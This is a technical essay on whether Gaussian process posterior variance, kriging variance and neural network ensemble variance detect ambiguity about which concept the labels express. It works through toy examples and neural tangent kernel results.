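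The posterior variance v(x) is the expected squared error of the posterior mean if the function is drawn from the Gaussian process, and the square of the largest possible error if the function has limited norm. These assumptions describe different functions. With a kernel such as the squared-exponential, a curve drawn from a Gaussian process almost never has a finite norm, because it is slightly too rough. In one of the review's plots, the functions of norm 1 stay entirely within one posterior standard deviation of the mean, while the random draws are inside that band for about 68% of their path.

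So v(x) measures the disagreement among all functions up to a certain norm that fit the data. Subtracting the posterior mean from each leaves the functions that are zero at the training inputs. The labels determine only how large their norm can be.

### The kriging variance

Geostatisticians, who estimate quantities such as ore grades from samples at scattered places, have argued about this variance for decades. Their method, kriging, predicts the value at an unsampled place as a weighted sum of the sampled values. The weights come from a covariance function, which they usually get by fitting a variogram, a curve that shows how the difference between two values grows with the distance between them. When the mean is known and the measurements are exact, kriging is Gaussian process regression without noise, and the kriging variance is v(x).

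Bohling's (2005) *Kriging*, a set of lecture slides from the Kansas Geological Survey, uses six nearby wells to estimate the porosity of rock at one location as 12.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.49%. Wells 1 and 6 are about equally far from the location, but well 1 gets a weight of 0.15 and well 6 gets almost none, because well 5 is only 447 metres from well 6 and supplies nearly the same information. Bohling points out that the porosities at wells 5 and 6 could be very different without changing the weights or the standard deviation. He describes the resulting map of errors as basically a rescaled map of the distance to the nearest well. This is fair for scattered wells and a covariance that falls with distance, although the variance also accounts for redundant wells like 5 and 6.

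Journel and Rossi were harsher in an appendix to a paper on trend models in kriging. They called the kriging variance merely a ranking of data configurations that depends on the variogram model, and held that it generally does not measure local accuracy. Goovaerts (1998), in *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, an email to a geostatistics mailing list, complained that people often misuse it as a measure of reliability. This use assumes homoscedasticity, meaning that the size of the errors depends on where the samples lie and not on their values. Goovaerts thought this assumption rarely holds, because some parts of a study area usually vary more than others. He added that using the kriging variance to choose where to sample next only leads to places with few samples, which can be found without geostatistics.

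One of the remedies he discussed rescales the variogram around each location so that its upper limit matches the variance of the nearby data. This leaves the predictions unchanged but widens the error bars where neighbouring values vary a lot.

Another is cross-validation, in which we leave out one measurement at a time, predict it from the rest, and divide the squared error by the kriging variance. The ratio should average about 1. In the two-point example it is 0.24 for the labels (1, 1), 4.1 for (1, −1), and about 41,000 for (100, −100), so a badly wrong kernel is easy to detect. But cross-validation produces errors only at places that already have measurements, and Goovaerts notes that it can't identify where to take new ones.

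For that purpose he recommended conditional simulation, which generates perhaps a hundred random maps that agree with the measurements and checks how widely their values spread at each location. This doesn't help if the simulation is Gaussian with the same covariance, because the spread converges to the kriging variance as the number of maps grows. It can help if the simulation uses a different model. Suppose the logarithm of an ore grade follows the Gaussian process of the two-point example. At 0.5 the logarithm has a variance of 0.030 whatever the measured values are, but the grade itself has a standard deviation of 0.54 if both measured logarithms are 1 and 0.18 if they are 1 and −1. The grade is more uncertain where the predicted grade is higher. Goovaerts warned that results on the original scale are very sensitive to the variogram, since the conversion exponentiates both the estimate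 and its variance.

Yamamoto proposed replacing the kriging variance with an interpolation variance, which is the average squared difference between the nearby measurements and the estimate, weighted by the kriging weights. Halfway between the two training inputs, each weight is 1/2 when the weights must sum to 1. The interpolation variance there is 0 for the labels (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), so it does depend on the labels. But it does not measure novelty, because when the labels are equal it is 0 everywhere, including at an input of 300, where the data provide almost no information.

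Defenders of the kriging variance reply that if the covariance model describes the field correctly and the values are jointly Gaussian, v(x) is exactly the expected squared error at x, whatever the labels, so a measure that depended on the labels would be worse. Kanagawa and colleagues similarly note that a Gaussian process 95% interval need not contain the true value 95% of the time unless the true function could plausibly be a draw from the prior.

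The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how often a single covariance model is good enough. If a field is flat in the north and rugged in the south, with wells on an even grid, one model fitted to the whole field would give the same error bars in both halves, too wide in the north and too narrow in the south. A defender would fit a separate model to each half, which corrects the error bars.

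## When do novelty and concept ambiguity come apart?

Novelty and concept ambiguity coincide when two features agree in every training input. Take a linear model with two features, f(x) = w1 x1 + w2 x2, whose weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and there is no noise. For the tank photographs, x1 could be 1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't, and x2 could be 1 for sunshine and −1 for cloud. The labels at these inputs determine the sum of the two weights and nothing else:

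```
f(2, 2)  = 2 (w1 + w2)      posterior variance 0
f(1, -1) = w1 - w2          posterior variance 2
```

Under the prior, the difference between the weights is independent of their sum, so the variance at (1, −1), a tank under cloud, stays at its prior value of 2. The concepts "tank" and "sunshine" both fit the photographs. They agree at (2, 2) but give opposite labels to (1, −1), so the concept ambiguity there is 1 bit if the two are equally likely.

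A label-free score can find this ambiguity because the agreement between the features depends only on the inputs. Any label for a tank in sunshine would fit a rule based on the first feature exactly as well as the same rule based on the second.

Machine-learning researchers call such problems underspecified. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the word when several features each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. When the features are perfectly correlated, any of them could be the right one, and choosing between them takes more information about the task. But features can meet this definition without being perfectly correlated, because accuracy also depends on the labels. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) likewise describes underspecification as a property of the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*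 (2023) treats misleading correlations as one form of "task ambiguity", in which more than one task is consistent with the examples.

### The same inputs with different labels

In the three-feature example, a teacher sorts objects by one of three equally likely concepts. Colour gives 1 to red objects and −1 to blue ones, shape gives 1 to round objects and −1 to square ones, and size gives 1 to large objects and −1 to small ones. Each object is a list of its colour, shape and size, in that order.

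The teacher gives the label 1 to a large red round object, (1, 1, 1). This label fits all three concepts, so we can't use it to tell which one the teacher has in mind. Next the teacher labels a small red square, (1, −1, −1). We want to predict the label of a small red round object, (1, 1, −1).

If the small red square is labelled 1, only colour fits both labels, so the small red round object must also be 1 and the ambiguity is 0 bits. If the small red square is labelled −1, shape and size both fit but colour doesn't. Shape predicts 1 for the small red round object and size predicts −1, so the ambiguity is 1 bit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* has a similar toy problem in which the data rule out colour but leave shape and size.

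Now fit a linear Gaussian process to the same data, with independent weights of variance 1 and no noise. The prior variance at the small red round object is 3. The formulas give:

```
K = [  3  -1 ]      k_x = [ 1 ]      K^-1 k_x = [ 1/2 ]
    [ -1   3 ]            [ 1 ]                 [ 1/2 ]

m = (y_1 + y_2) / 2
v = 3 - (1/2 + 1/2) = 2
```

| Label of the small red square | Concepts that fit | Ambiguity at (1, 1, −1) | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
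|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | 0 bits | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | shape, size | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |

The two labels determine w1 and the sum w2 + w3. The prediction for the small red round object is w1 + (w2 − w3), and the labels give no information about w2 − w3, which has a variance of 2. If the labels give w1 = 1 and w2 + w3 = 0, for example, every function of the form "colour + c × (shape − size)" fits the data. With c = 3, the value for the small red round object is 7.

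The same problem affects any score that uses only the inputs, whether it measures distance, leverage or density. Such a score has the same value in both rows of the table, so it cannot equal the ambiguity in both. The small red square gets the label 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the ambiguity is 2/3 of a bit on average, and a label-free score could at best equal this average.

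### False alarm and silence

In the first row of the table, the posterior variance is two thirds of its prior value at an object whose label we already know. This is a false alarm, meaning that the posterior variance is high where there is no concept ambiguity. A system that asked the teacher about every high-variance input would ask whether the small red round object counts, although the teacher's two answers already determine its label.

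The opposite error is silence, where the variance is low but the concept is ambiguous. We can produce it by reducing the prior variances of w2 and w3 from 1 to 0.01, as someone might who expected shape and size to matter little. The variance at the small red round object is then:

```
var(w2 - w3) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02
```

If the small red square gets the label −1, shape and size both still fit the labels, and they still give the small red round object opposite labels. With equal weight on the two concepts, the ambiguity remains 1 bit. The Gaussian process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the two concepts' labels for the object, 1 and −1, are each about seven standard deviations from its prediction.

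The teacher's label contradicts the prior that ruled out shape and size, so that prior is not a good reason to say there was no ambiguity to find. Under the new kernel, the labels (1, −1) have about 2 × 10^-11 times the probability density of (1, 1). The marginal likelihood is therefore clear evidence that something is wrong, while the variance is 0.02 for both pairs of labels.

A threshold of 0.01 would still catch the ambiguous object, and no other combination of the three features has a higher variance. But adding a fourth feature can easily break this ranking. Suppose the feature is 1 if the object has a sticker and 0 otherwise, its weight has prior variance 1, and neither training object had a sticker. A large red round object with a sticker then has a variance of 1, fifty times that of the small red round object, even though all three concepts give it the label 1. A learner that chose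 its only question by variance would ask about the sticker and never find out whether the teacher meant shape or size.

An ensemble of neural networks can also fail to reveal that a concept is ambiguous. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) considers training sets in which the labels correlate completely with a misleading feature. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to settle on the same explanation, because each is biased towards simple functions. Their agreement therefore doesn't reveal that other explanations also fit the data.

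Large image classifiers can also be uncertain about images that are ambiguous but not novel. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that come from a different source than the training data, and many methods do this by checking whether a classifier is unsure of an image's class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested such methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers were unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several correct labels, although these photographs came from the training distribution. The methods could hardly distinguish them from images of classes the classifiers had never seen, scoring about 0.6 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

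The reverse error, in which novel images pass as familiar, was also common. Pictures of striped textures, which were not from the training distribution, got about the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of novel ones on average.

These experiments infer novelty from uncertainty about labels, whereas using v(x) to find ambiguous concepts means inferring uncertainty about labels from novelty. A photograph with two correct labels is also not quite a case of concept ambiguity, since the classifier may have learned both classes well. Still, Li and colleagues found that the errors persisted with ensembles and larger models, so a badly built detector is a less likely explanation.

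### The variance as disagreement

The strongest defence of the posterior variance is that it already measures disagreement among the functions that fit the data. When the noise is equal everywhere, it is highest at the same input as the mutual-information score of Houlsby and colleagues. On this view, the three-feature example shows a fault in the prior, and v(x) is correct given that prior.

Researchers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows this with a small example. Suppose that only two models remain after training, one certain that the label is 0 and the other certain that it is 1. Uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain. If it means distance from the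 training data, it depends on how much data lay near the input.

Someone who has heard the teacher's −1 is in the same position as this learner, with shape and size as the two models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly criticizes papers for using density, information and variance to define what is supposedly one concept.

In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the posterior variance v(x) can serve as a measure of disagreement, information and novelty, so the three are easy to confuse. It is the variance of the remaining functions at x, it determines how much information a label at x would give, and it depends only on where the training inputs lie. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes mutual information for measuring divergence rather than ignorance. Divergence is the relevant quantity when deciding whether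 to ask which concept the teacher meant, provided that it is divergence between the concepts.

The defence is that after the label 1 at the small red square, the functions "colour + c × (shape − size)" are still possible. If we take them seriously, we don't know the value at the small red round object, and a variance of 2 is right. The problem is therefore the prior, which allows every combination of weights and gives the three concepts, each a single point, a total probability of zero.

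To test this, we can choose the prior to suit the concepts as well as a Gaussian can. Under the three equally likely concepts, each weight has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, and each pair has a covariance of −1/9. Give a Gaussian prior the same means, variances and covariances, and compare its predictions for the small red round object with the correct ones:

| Label of the small red square | Mean over the concepts | Gaussian process mean | Variance over the concepts | Gaussian process variance |
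|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Both means are exactly right, but the variance is 2/3 in both cases, when it should be 0 for one label and 1 for the other. The 2/3 is the average of those two values, weighted by how likely each label was. No other Gaussian prior could do better in both cases, because its variance would also be the same for both labels, and any single value is off by at least 1/2 for one of them. The defence is therefore correct that the fault lies in the prior, but every Gaussian prior has this fault.

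Measuring in bits doesn't help either. With the original unit weights and a noise variance of 0.1, a label for the small red round object would give about 2.2 bits of information about the function, whichever label the small red square got. Identifying one of three equally likely concepts takes only 1.58 bits, and if the square's label was 1, there is nothing left to learn about the concept. The extra information is about numbers like c, which don't interest the teacher.

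*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes a score that excludes irrelevant information. This score, the expected predictive information gain, measures how much we expect a new label to reduce our uncertainty about the labels at the inputs we care about. But in Gaussian process regression it is computed only from posterior variances and covariances, so it doesn't depend on the observed labels either.

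The posterior variance correctly measures disagreement among the functions that a Gaussian prior allows, but those functions are not the alternatives that a teacher's labels decide between. A prior that treats the concepts as discrete alternatives can't be a single Gaussian process, but it can be a mixture of several.

Suppose f is the price of a house, and the features describe its floor area, its age and its distance from the station. We wouldn't expect the price to depend on exactly one of these, and weights of any size are plausible. After two sales we know two combinations of the weights but not a third, so a large variance is justified for a house whose price depends on the third. The defence works for problems like this one, but it fails when someone has a particular category in mind and the learner has to find out which, as with the tanks.

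### Errors that the variance omits

A separate complaint about posterior variance is that it leaves out the error from using the wrong model. This would be a problem even for someone uninterested in concepts.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, with a gap between them. In the gap, the true function went far outside the error bars. They then fitted a second Gaussian process with five more points, and its standard deviation was close to zero everywhere. The first model's error in the gap had no effect on the second model's variance, so a learner that used this variance to choose where to measure would have no reason to return to the gap.

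One proposal is to measure epistemic uncertainty by the excess risk, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor. With squared error, this is the squared difference between the prediction and the true mean. To estimate it, a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors on data the first model has not seen. When the learner collects its own data, each new point can test the current model before the model trains on it. The resulting score does depend on the labels, because the errors do.

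In the three-feature example, the excess risk is close to what we want. With unit weights, the Gaussian process correctly predicts 1 for the small red round object after the label 1, so the excess risk is 0. After the label −1 it predicts 0, while the truth is either 1 or −1, so the excess risk is 1. It is also 1 under the prior that caused the silence. But we still have to estimate it, and the informative errors are on objects whose shape and size have different labels. Labelling one such object would already tell us which concept the teacher meant.

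Excess risk and concept ambiguity can also differ. If a predictor uses size, its excess risk at the small red round object is 0 when the teacher meant size and 4 when the teacher meant shape. The ambiguity is 1 bit in both cases, because it depends on which concepts fit the data, not on whether the predictor uses the right one.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Position* that estimates of epistemic uncertainty omit more than the error of a poorly chosen model class. Regularization introduces bias when data are limited, and variation comes from both the particular training set and the randomness of training, such as a network's initial weights. An ensemble of networks trained on the same data reflects only the randomness of training.

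One study compared a ten-network ensemble with a reference made by drawing 20 training sets from a known function and training ten networks on each. The ensemble underestimated the variance. In a region where the function was hard to learn, its epistemic estimate was low even though its predictions were clearly wrong, and it counted much of the error as noise. The other methods tested also gave estimates below the reference, and the study recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

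For Gaussian processes this criticism needs some qualification, because v(x) does include bias. Write the posterior mean as a^T y. The posterior variance then splits into two parts:

```
v(x) = s^2 a^T a  +  average over the prior of ( a^T f(X) - f(x) )^2
```

f(X) is the vector of the function's values at the training inputs. The first part is the variation that label noise causes in the prediction. The second is the squared bias, averaged over functions drawn from the prior.

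In the earlier regression f(x) = wx, with measurements at the inputs 1 and 2 and prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior variance at x = 1 is 1/6. Of this, 5/36 comes from measurement noise and 1/36 is the squared bias averaged over the prior. If the true slope is 6, the squared bias is 1 and the expected squared error is 1.14, about seven times the reported variance. The variance therefore accounts for the bias that is typical under the prior, but it can understate the error when the true function is not typical of the prior.

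v(x) is also not always a lower bound. In the three-feature example, after the label 1 is observed, v(x) is 2 at an object whose prediction is exactly right. Correcting for a wrong model can make an estimate larger, which may fix some cases where the variance is too low, but it doesn't fix cases where the variance is high and the prediction is right.

### Concepts that more data cannot separate

In the tank example, another thousand photographs from the same two days would not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, studies this situation in general. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove and measure it by mutual information. Young constructs a case where the definition and the measure contradict each other.

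A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips independent of J. At the input 1, the label equals J. The mutual information between J and the label at 1 stays at 1 bit however many training examples we collect at 0, but observing a single label at 1 reduces it to zero. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of data we can collect, and calls the uncertainty in this example mechanism-reducible because removing it requires data from a different source.

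This result applies exactly to confounded features. Let J indicate whether the teacher meant "tank" or "sunshine". Young's argument requires that the labels at the training inputs have the same distribution for both values of J. They do, because both concepts label a tank in sunshine 1 and an empty forest under cloud −1. After training on any number of photographs of those two kinds, the ambiguity at a tank under cloud is therefore still 1 bit. Testing on held-out photographs from the same two days would not reveal the problem, because both concepts label all of them correctly.

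Young also considers training data in which a small share of the examples comes from the informative input. If 1% of the photographs broke the correlation, by showing a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sunshine, one such photograph would remove the ambiguity. The expected ambiguity after n photographs would therefore be 0.99^n bits, which is 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500.

According to Young, reporting epistemic uncertainty as a single number conflates two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. A Gaussian process avoids this for confounded features. The covariance between the function's values at (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so we can calculate in advance that labeling another tank in sunshine would not reduce the variance at a tank under cloud, while labeling a tank under cloud would reduce it to zero.

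The three-feature example doesn't meet Young's condition, because the label of the small red square depends on the concept. Young's measure is also an average over the data sets that could have occurred. At the small red round object it is 0.92 bits before any labels and 0.67 after both labels, however often the teacher repeats them. The 0.67 is again a weighted average of 0 and 1, so we can't tell from it whether our own data set is ambiguous. To find out, we need the mutual information given the labels the teacher actually gave.

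Labels can even increase ambiguity. In an extreme example from Young, the hidden bit and the label we want to predict are independent coin flips, and a sensor reports whether they match. We could learn nothing about the hidden bit from the label until we read the sensor, after which the label would determine it completely, so the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. By contrast, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel never rises when we add data. At the small red round object, with unit weights, the variance falls from 3 to 2.67 after the first label and to 2 after the second. If the second label is −1, the ambiguity meanwhile rises from 0.92 bits to 1.

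## Do infinitely wide neural networks inherit this?

Infinitely wide neural networks do inherit this in the limit that theorists understand best. As a network's layers grow wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process, both before training and after training on squared error. The variance after training doesn't depend on the labels.

This matters because people often estimate a network's uncertainty with a deep ensemble. They train several networks on the same data from different random initial parameters and take the variance of the predictions. This variance seems better than v(x) at detecting ambiguous concepts, because every network has fitted the labels and different networks could have learned different concepts.

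### The untrained network

Take a network with one hidden layer of h units and no bias terms:

```
f(x) = sqrt(2/h) × sum_j a_j max(0, w_j · x)
```

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' values. Before training, all the weights are independent standard normal draws.

The output at any input is then a sum of h independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as h grows. The same holds for the outputs at several inputs jointly, which makes the infinitely wide network a Gaussian process. Radford Neal and Christopher Williams pioneered this connection in 1996, and Jaehoon Lee and colleagues worked it out for deep networks in 2018. The covariance function is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. In a deep network, each layer's kernel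 follows from the kernel of the layer below. For the network above, with θ the angle between x and x', it is:

```
k(x, x') = |x| |x'| ( sin θ + (π - θ) cos θ ) / π
```

If we conditioned this process on data exactly, as in ordinary Gaussian process regression, everything in the earlier sections would apply directly. But in practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which is a different procedure.

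### The trained network

When gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error at a training input x_i, it also changes the output at any other input x, in proportion to the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at x and x_i. This inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ(x, x'). In general it is random and changes during training, but Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, as the width grows, it converges to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. The wider the network, the less each parameter has to move to change the output by a given amount.

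With very small steps on the squared error, the output at x changes at the rate:

```
df_t(x)/dt = - sum_i Θ(x, x_i) ( f_t(x_i) - y_i )
```

When Θ is constant, this is a linear differential equation. The training errors decay exponentially to zero, and the network ends at:

```
f_inf(x) = f_0(x) + a^T ( y - f_0(X) ),     where a = Θ^-1 Θ_x
```

Here Θ without arguments is the matrix of NTK values on the training inputs, Θ_x is the vector of NTK values between x and each training input, and f_0(X) is the vector of the network's initial outputs at the training inputs. Training therefore takes the errors of the initial function and corrects them by kernel regression. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the result into a part that is the same for every network and a part that depends on the random initialisation:

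```
f_inf(x) = a^T y  +  [ f_0(x) - a^T f_0(X) ]
```

The labels appear only in a^T y, which is the mean. All the disagreement between networks comes from the bracket, where the initial function f_0 is a draw from the NNGP. With K and k_x now standing for the NNGP kernel's values, the ensemble variance is:

```
k(x, x) - 2 a^T k_x + a^T K a
```

The three-feature example shows what this means for an ambiguous concept. The training objects are the large red round one and the small red square, and the new object is the small red round one, whose label is ambiguous only if the square is labelled −1. For the one-hidden-layer network, the kernel values are:

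| Pair of objects | NNGP kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Any object with itself | 3 | 6 |
| New object with either training object | 1.51 | 2.12 |
| The two training objects | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Each entry of a is 2.12 / (6 + 0.12) = 0.346, and the ensemble variance at the new object is 3 − 2.09 + 0.84 = 1.75. The networks' predictions have a mean of 0.69 if the square's label is 1 and 0 if it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1.32 in both cases.

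The predictions also follow a bell curve in both cases. If the networks had learned different concepts after the label −1, half using shape and half using size, their predictions would cluster around 1 and −1. Such clusters can't form in this limit, because changing the labels only shifts the curve.

Stopping training early doesn't change this. Training to time t shrinks the errors by a matrix factor that depends only on the NTK and t, so we only need to replace a with another label-free vector. Labels can still enter through the choice of t if someone stops when held-out error is lowest. This resembles fitting a kernel's length-scale to the labels, since one choice applies to all inputs.

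### Networks that sample a posterior

The ensemble variance is not quite the posterior variance v(x) of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process posterior uses the same kernel to weight the data and to set how widely the functions spread. In the trained ensemble, the NTK determines the weights a, while the NNGP kernel determines the spread of the initial functions. The ensemble therefore cannot be interpreted as a Gaussian process posterior unless one kernel is a multiple of the other.

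Lee and colleagues noticed that training only the final layer removes the mismatch, because that layer's contribution to the NTK is exactly the NNGP kernel. The trained networks are then draws from the posterior with the NNGP kernel. The drawback is that the earlier layers remain random.

He and colleagues train every layer and change the network instead. They draw a second set of random parameters, set those in the final layer to zero, and take the inner product of this set with the network's parameter gradient at initialisation. They add the resulting random function of x to the network's output and keep it fixed during training. This function supplies the variance that the NNGP kernel lacks, so the modified network starts as a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NTK and ends training as a draw from the corresponding posterior. For noisy labels, they also add noise to the training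 targets and penalise large changes in the parameters.

In the three-feature example, the three procedures give these variances at the small red round object:

| Procedure | Variance if the square is labelled 1 | Variance if the square is labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Train the final layer | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Train all layers | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Train all layers, with the added random function | 4.54 | 4.54 |

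He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, their ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones, which is consistent with the example. They also report that modified ensembles of finite networks can outperform standard ones on inputs unlike the training data. The modification makes the ensemble Bayesian, but its variance still does not depend on the labels.

### Imitating a random network

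A recent theorem about random network distillation makes the absence of label information especially clear. Burda and colleagues introduced this method to help reinforcement-learning agents explore by measuring how novel an input is. It uses two networks with the same architecture but different random initial parameters. The target network stays fixed, while the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The predictor should match the target at familiar inputs but not at unfamiliar ones, so its squared error serves as a novelty score. Neither the training nor the score uses labels.

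Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that in the infinite-width limit the expected squared error of the predictor is twice the ensemble variance. (The corollary as printed omits the factor of 2, which appears in the paper's proof and in a later theorem.) The proof is short. Let e_t(x) be the difference between the predictor's output and the target's at time t. The predictor's training follows the same differential equation as before, with the target's outputs in place of the labels, and solving it gives:

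```
distillation error:           e_inf(x) = e_0(x) - a^T e_0(X)
ensemble member minus mean:              f_0(x) - a^T f_0(X)
```

The two expressions have the same form and the same weights a. The initial error e_0 is the difference between two independent random networks, so its covariance is twice the NNGP kernel. The squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance on average. For the small red round object, this average would be 3.50.

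The paper extends this to networks with many outputs, which is how people use distillation in practice. If a predictor and a target have m outputs each, half the mean squared error over the outputs has the same distribution at any input as the sample variance of an ensemble of m + 1 separately trained networks. This holds because the outputs become statistically independent in the infinite-width limit, even though they share hidden layers. Both quantities are distributed as the true ensemble variance times a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom, divided by m. The variance of five networks therefore has a relative standard error of 71%, compared with 6% for a distillation network with 512 outputs.

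For the tank photographs, the theorem implies that someone could compute the ensemble's uncertainty without knowing which photographs were labelled "tank". Running distillation on the unlabelled pictures would give the right scores whether the ensemble was trained on labels for tanks, labels for sunshine, or labels from coin flips. The predictor never receives a label, so its error can't contain evidence about which concepts fit the labels. The ensemble variance can't either, because it follows the same distribution.

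The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks with a particular scaling of their parameters, trained to convergence on a fixed dataset, using all the data at each infinitesimal step. In reinforcement learning, the dataset isn't fixed because the agent keeps collecting new data.

To test whether the result holds at finite width, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian and evaluated them on 5,000 more. They compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the error of one distillation network with 512 outputs. As the layers widened, the average discrepancy between the two scores fell sharply, and the scores became more strongly correlated and closer in scale. The trend was already visible at widths used in practice.

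This is good evidence that the formulas are right, but the test used conditions that favour them, with ten training points, full-batch training and the parameter scaling that the theory assumes. The ensemble also fitted only one target function. A more direct test of label independence would retrain the ensemble on several labellings of the same ten points and compare the variances. Zanger and colleagues describe the relationship for finite networks that learn features as an open question.

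They also show how to obtain posterior samples. If the target network is replaced by a random function like the one He and colleagues add, the prediction error becomes a draw from the posterior with the NTK as its kernel, but with zero mean. Adding an estimate of the posterior mean gives a complete posterior sample. Only that estimate requires labels, so all the uncertainty can be computed before the labels are available.

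### Ensembles with a limited number of features

Labels can affect the ensemble variance when the networks have finite width. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a simple case where each network has D fixed random hidden features and only the output weights are trained. D is larger than the number of training points, N, so many settings of the output weights fit the labels exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. The networks in an ensemble differ only in their random features.

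These networks start with output weights of zero, so their initial functions don't differ. If every label is 0, they all predict 0 everywhere, and the ensemble variance is 0 even at inputs far from the data.

With other labels, the variance depends on how the features are distributed. The simplest case is Gaussian features, meaning that each feature is itself a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel k. A feature's value at a new input x then splits into a part that its values at the training inputs predict and an independent remainder with variance v(x). The predictable parts add up to the same prediction in every network, namely the posterior mean. The networks disagree only because each sums its own remainders, multiplied by its output weights. The ensemble variance is therefore v(x) times the average squared output weight, which comes to:

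```
ensemble variance = v(x) × ( y^T K^-1 y ) / ( D - N - 1 )
```

The numerator is the squared RKHS norm, or complexity, of the posterior mean. The formula needs D to be larger than N + 1. In the two-point example, with training inputs 0 and 1 and D = 10 features, it gives:

| Labels at 0 and 1 | Ensemble variance at 0.5 | Ensemble variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0054 | 0.173 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.022 | 0.707 |
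| 100 and −100 | 221 | 7,071 |

The labels now strongly affect the variance, but only through one number that multiplies it everywhere. The variance at 3 is always 32 times the variance at 0.5, so the inputs rank in the same order as under v(x).

This multiplier doesn't measure concept ambiguity. In the three-feature example with the linear kernel and 13 Gaussian features, if the small red square is labelled 1, the smallest-norm function that fits is "colour", with a squared norm of 1. If it is labelled −1, the smallest-norm function is the average of shape and size, with a squared norm of 1/2. The labels do affect the ensemble variance at the small red round object, but it is higher in the first case (0.2), where only one concept fits, than in the second (0.1), where two concepts fit and give opposite answers.

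### Features that are not Gaussian

Real networks don't have Gaussian features. For example, a ReLU unit with a single number as its input has one weight and one bias. If the unit is active at two training inputs, its values there determine both parameters and hence its value everywhere else. This leaves no independent remainder, so the argument above fails.

Dern and colleagues tested how much this matters with 6 training points, drawn from a sine function with a little noise, and 200 ReLU features. They estimated the ensemble variance from 20,000 models and plotted it beside the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the matching kernel. The two curves had substantially different shapes. The mismatch also appeared with another activation function, with two-dimensional inputs and with different random seeds. They also constructed an example with one training input and one feature,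 in which two new inputs have the same v(x) but ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 1.8.

When features are not Gaussian, labels can change how inputs rank by variance as well as the overall scale of the variance. Suppose half the features respond only to sunny photographs and the other half only to cloudy ones, so that the network consists of two separate models, and we train on one photograph of each kind. If the sunny photograph is labelled 1 and the cloudy one 0, every network in the ensemble predicts 0 for all cloudy photographs, and their predictions differ only for sunny ones. If we swap the labels, their predictions differ only for cloudy ones.

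However, this effect depends on which label is coded as zero, not on ambiguity, since the number of concepts that fit the photographs doesn't enter the calculation. If we used 1 and −1 instead, swapping the labels would leave the variances unchanged.

Dern and colleagues interpret the ensemble variance differently. They prove that, under mild conditions on the features, the average of infinitely many such networks makes the same prediction at every input as a single network with infinitely many features. The variance at x is therefore the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite network and an infinitely wide one. In their view, it measures how much predictions would change if we increased the model's capacity, and it is not a conventional kind of uncertainty unless the features are Gaussian. With 6 training points, going from 200 to 400 features divides the variance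 in the Gaussian formula by 393/193, or about 2, even though no data have been added.

Earlier experiments by Abe and colleagues suggest the same for real networks. An ensemble, such as one of four ResNet-18 image classifiers, made predictions similar to those of a single network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Dern and colleagues made a similar comparison using three-layer networks trained on 12,000 records of California house prices. Once the individual networks had more parameters than data points, the ensembles made much the same errors as one large network.

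One of their results didn't fit the theory, which treats a large network and a large ensemble as interchangeable. Two large ensembles agreed with each other more closely than either did with a single large network. They suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but didn't investigate.

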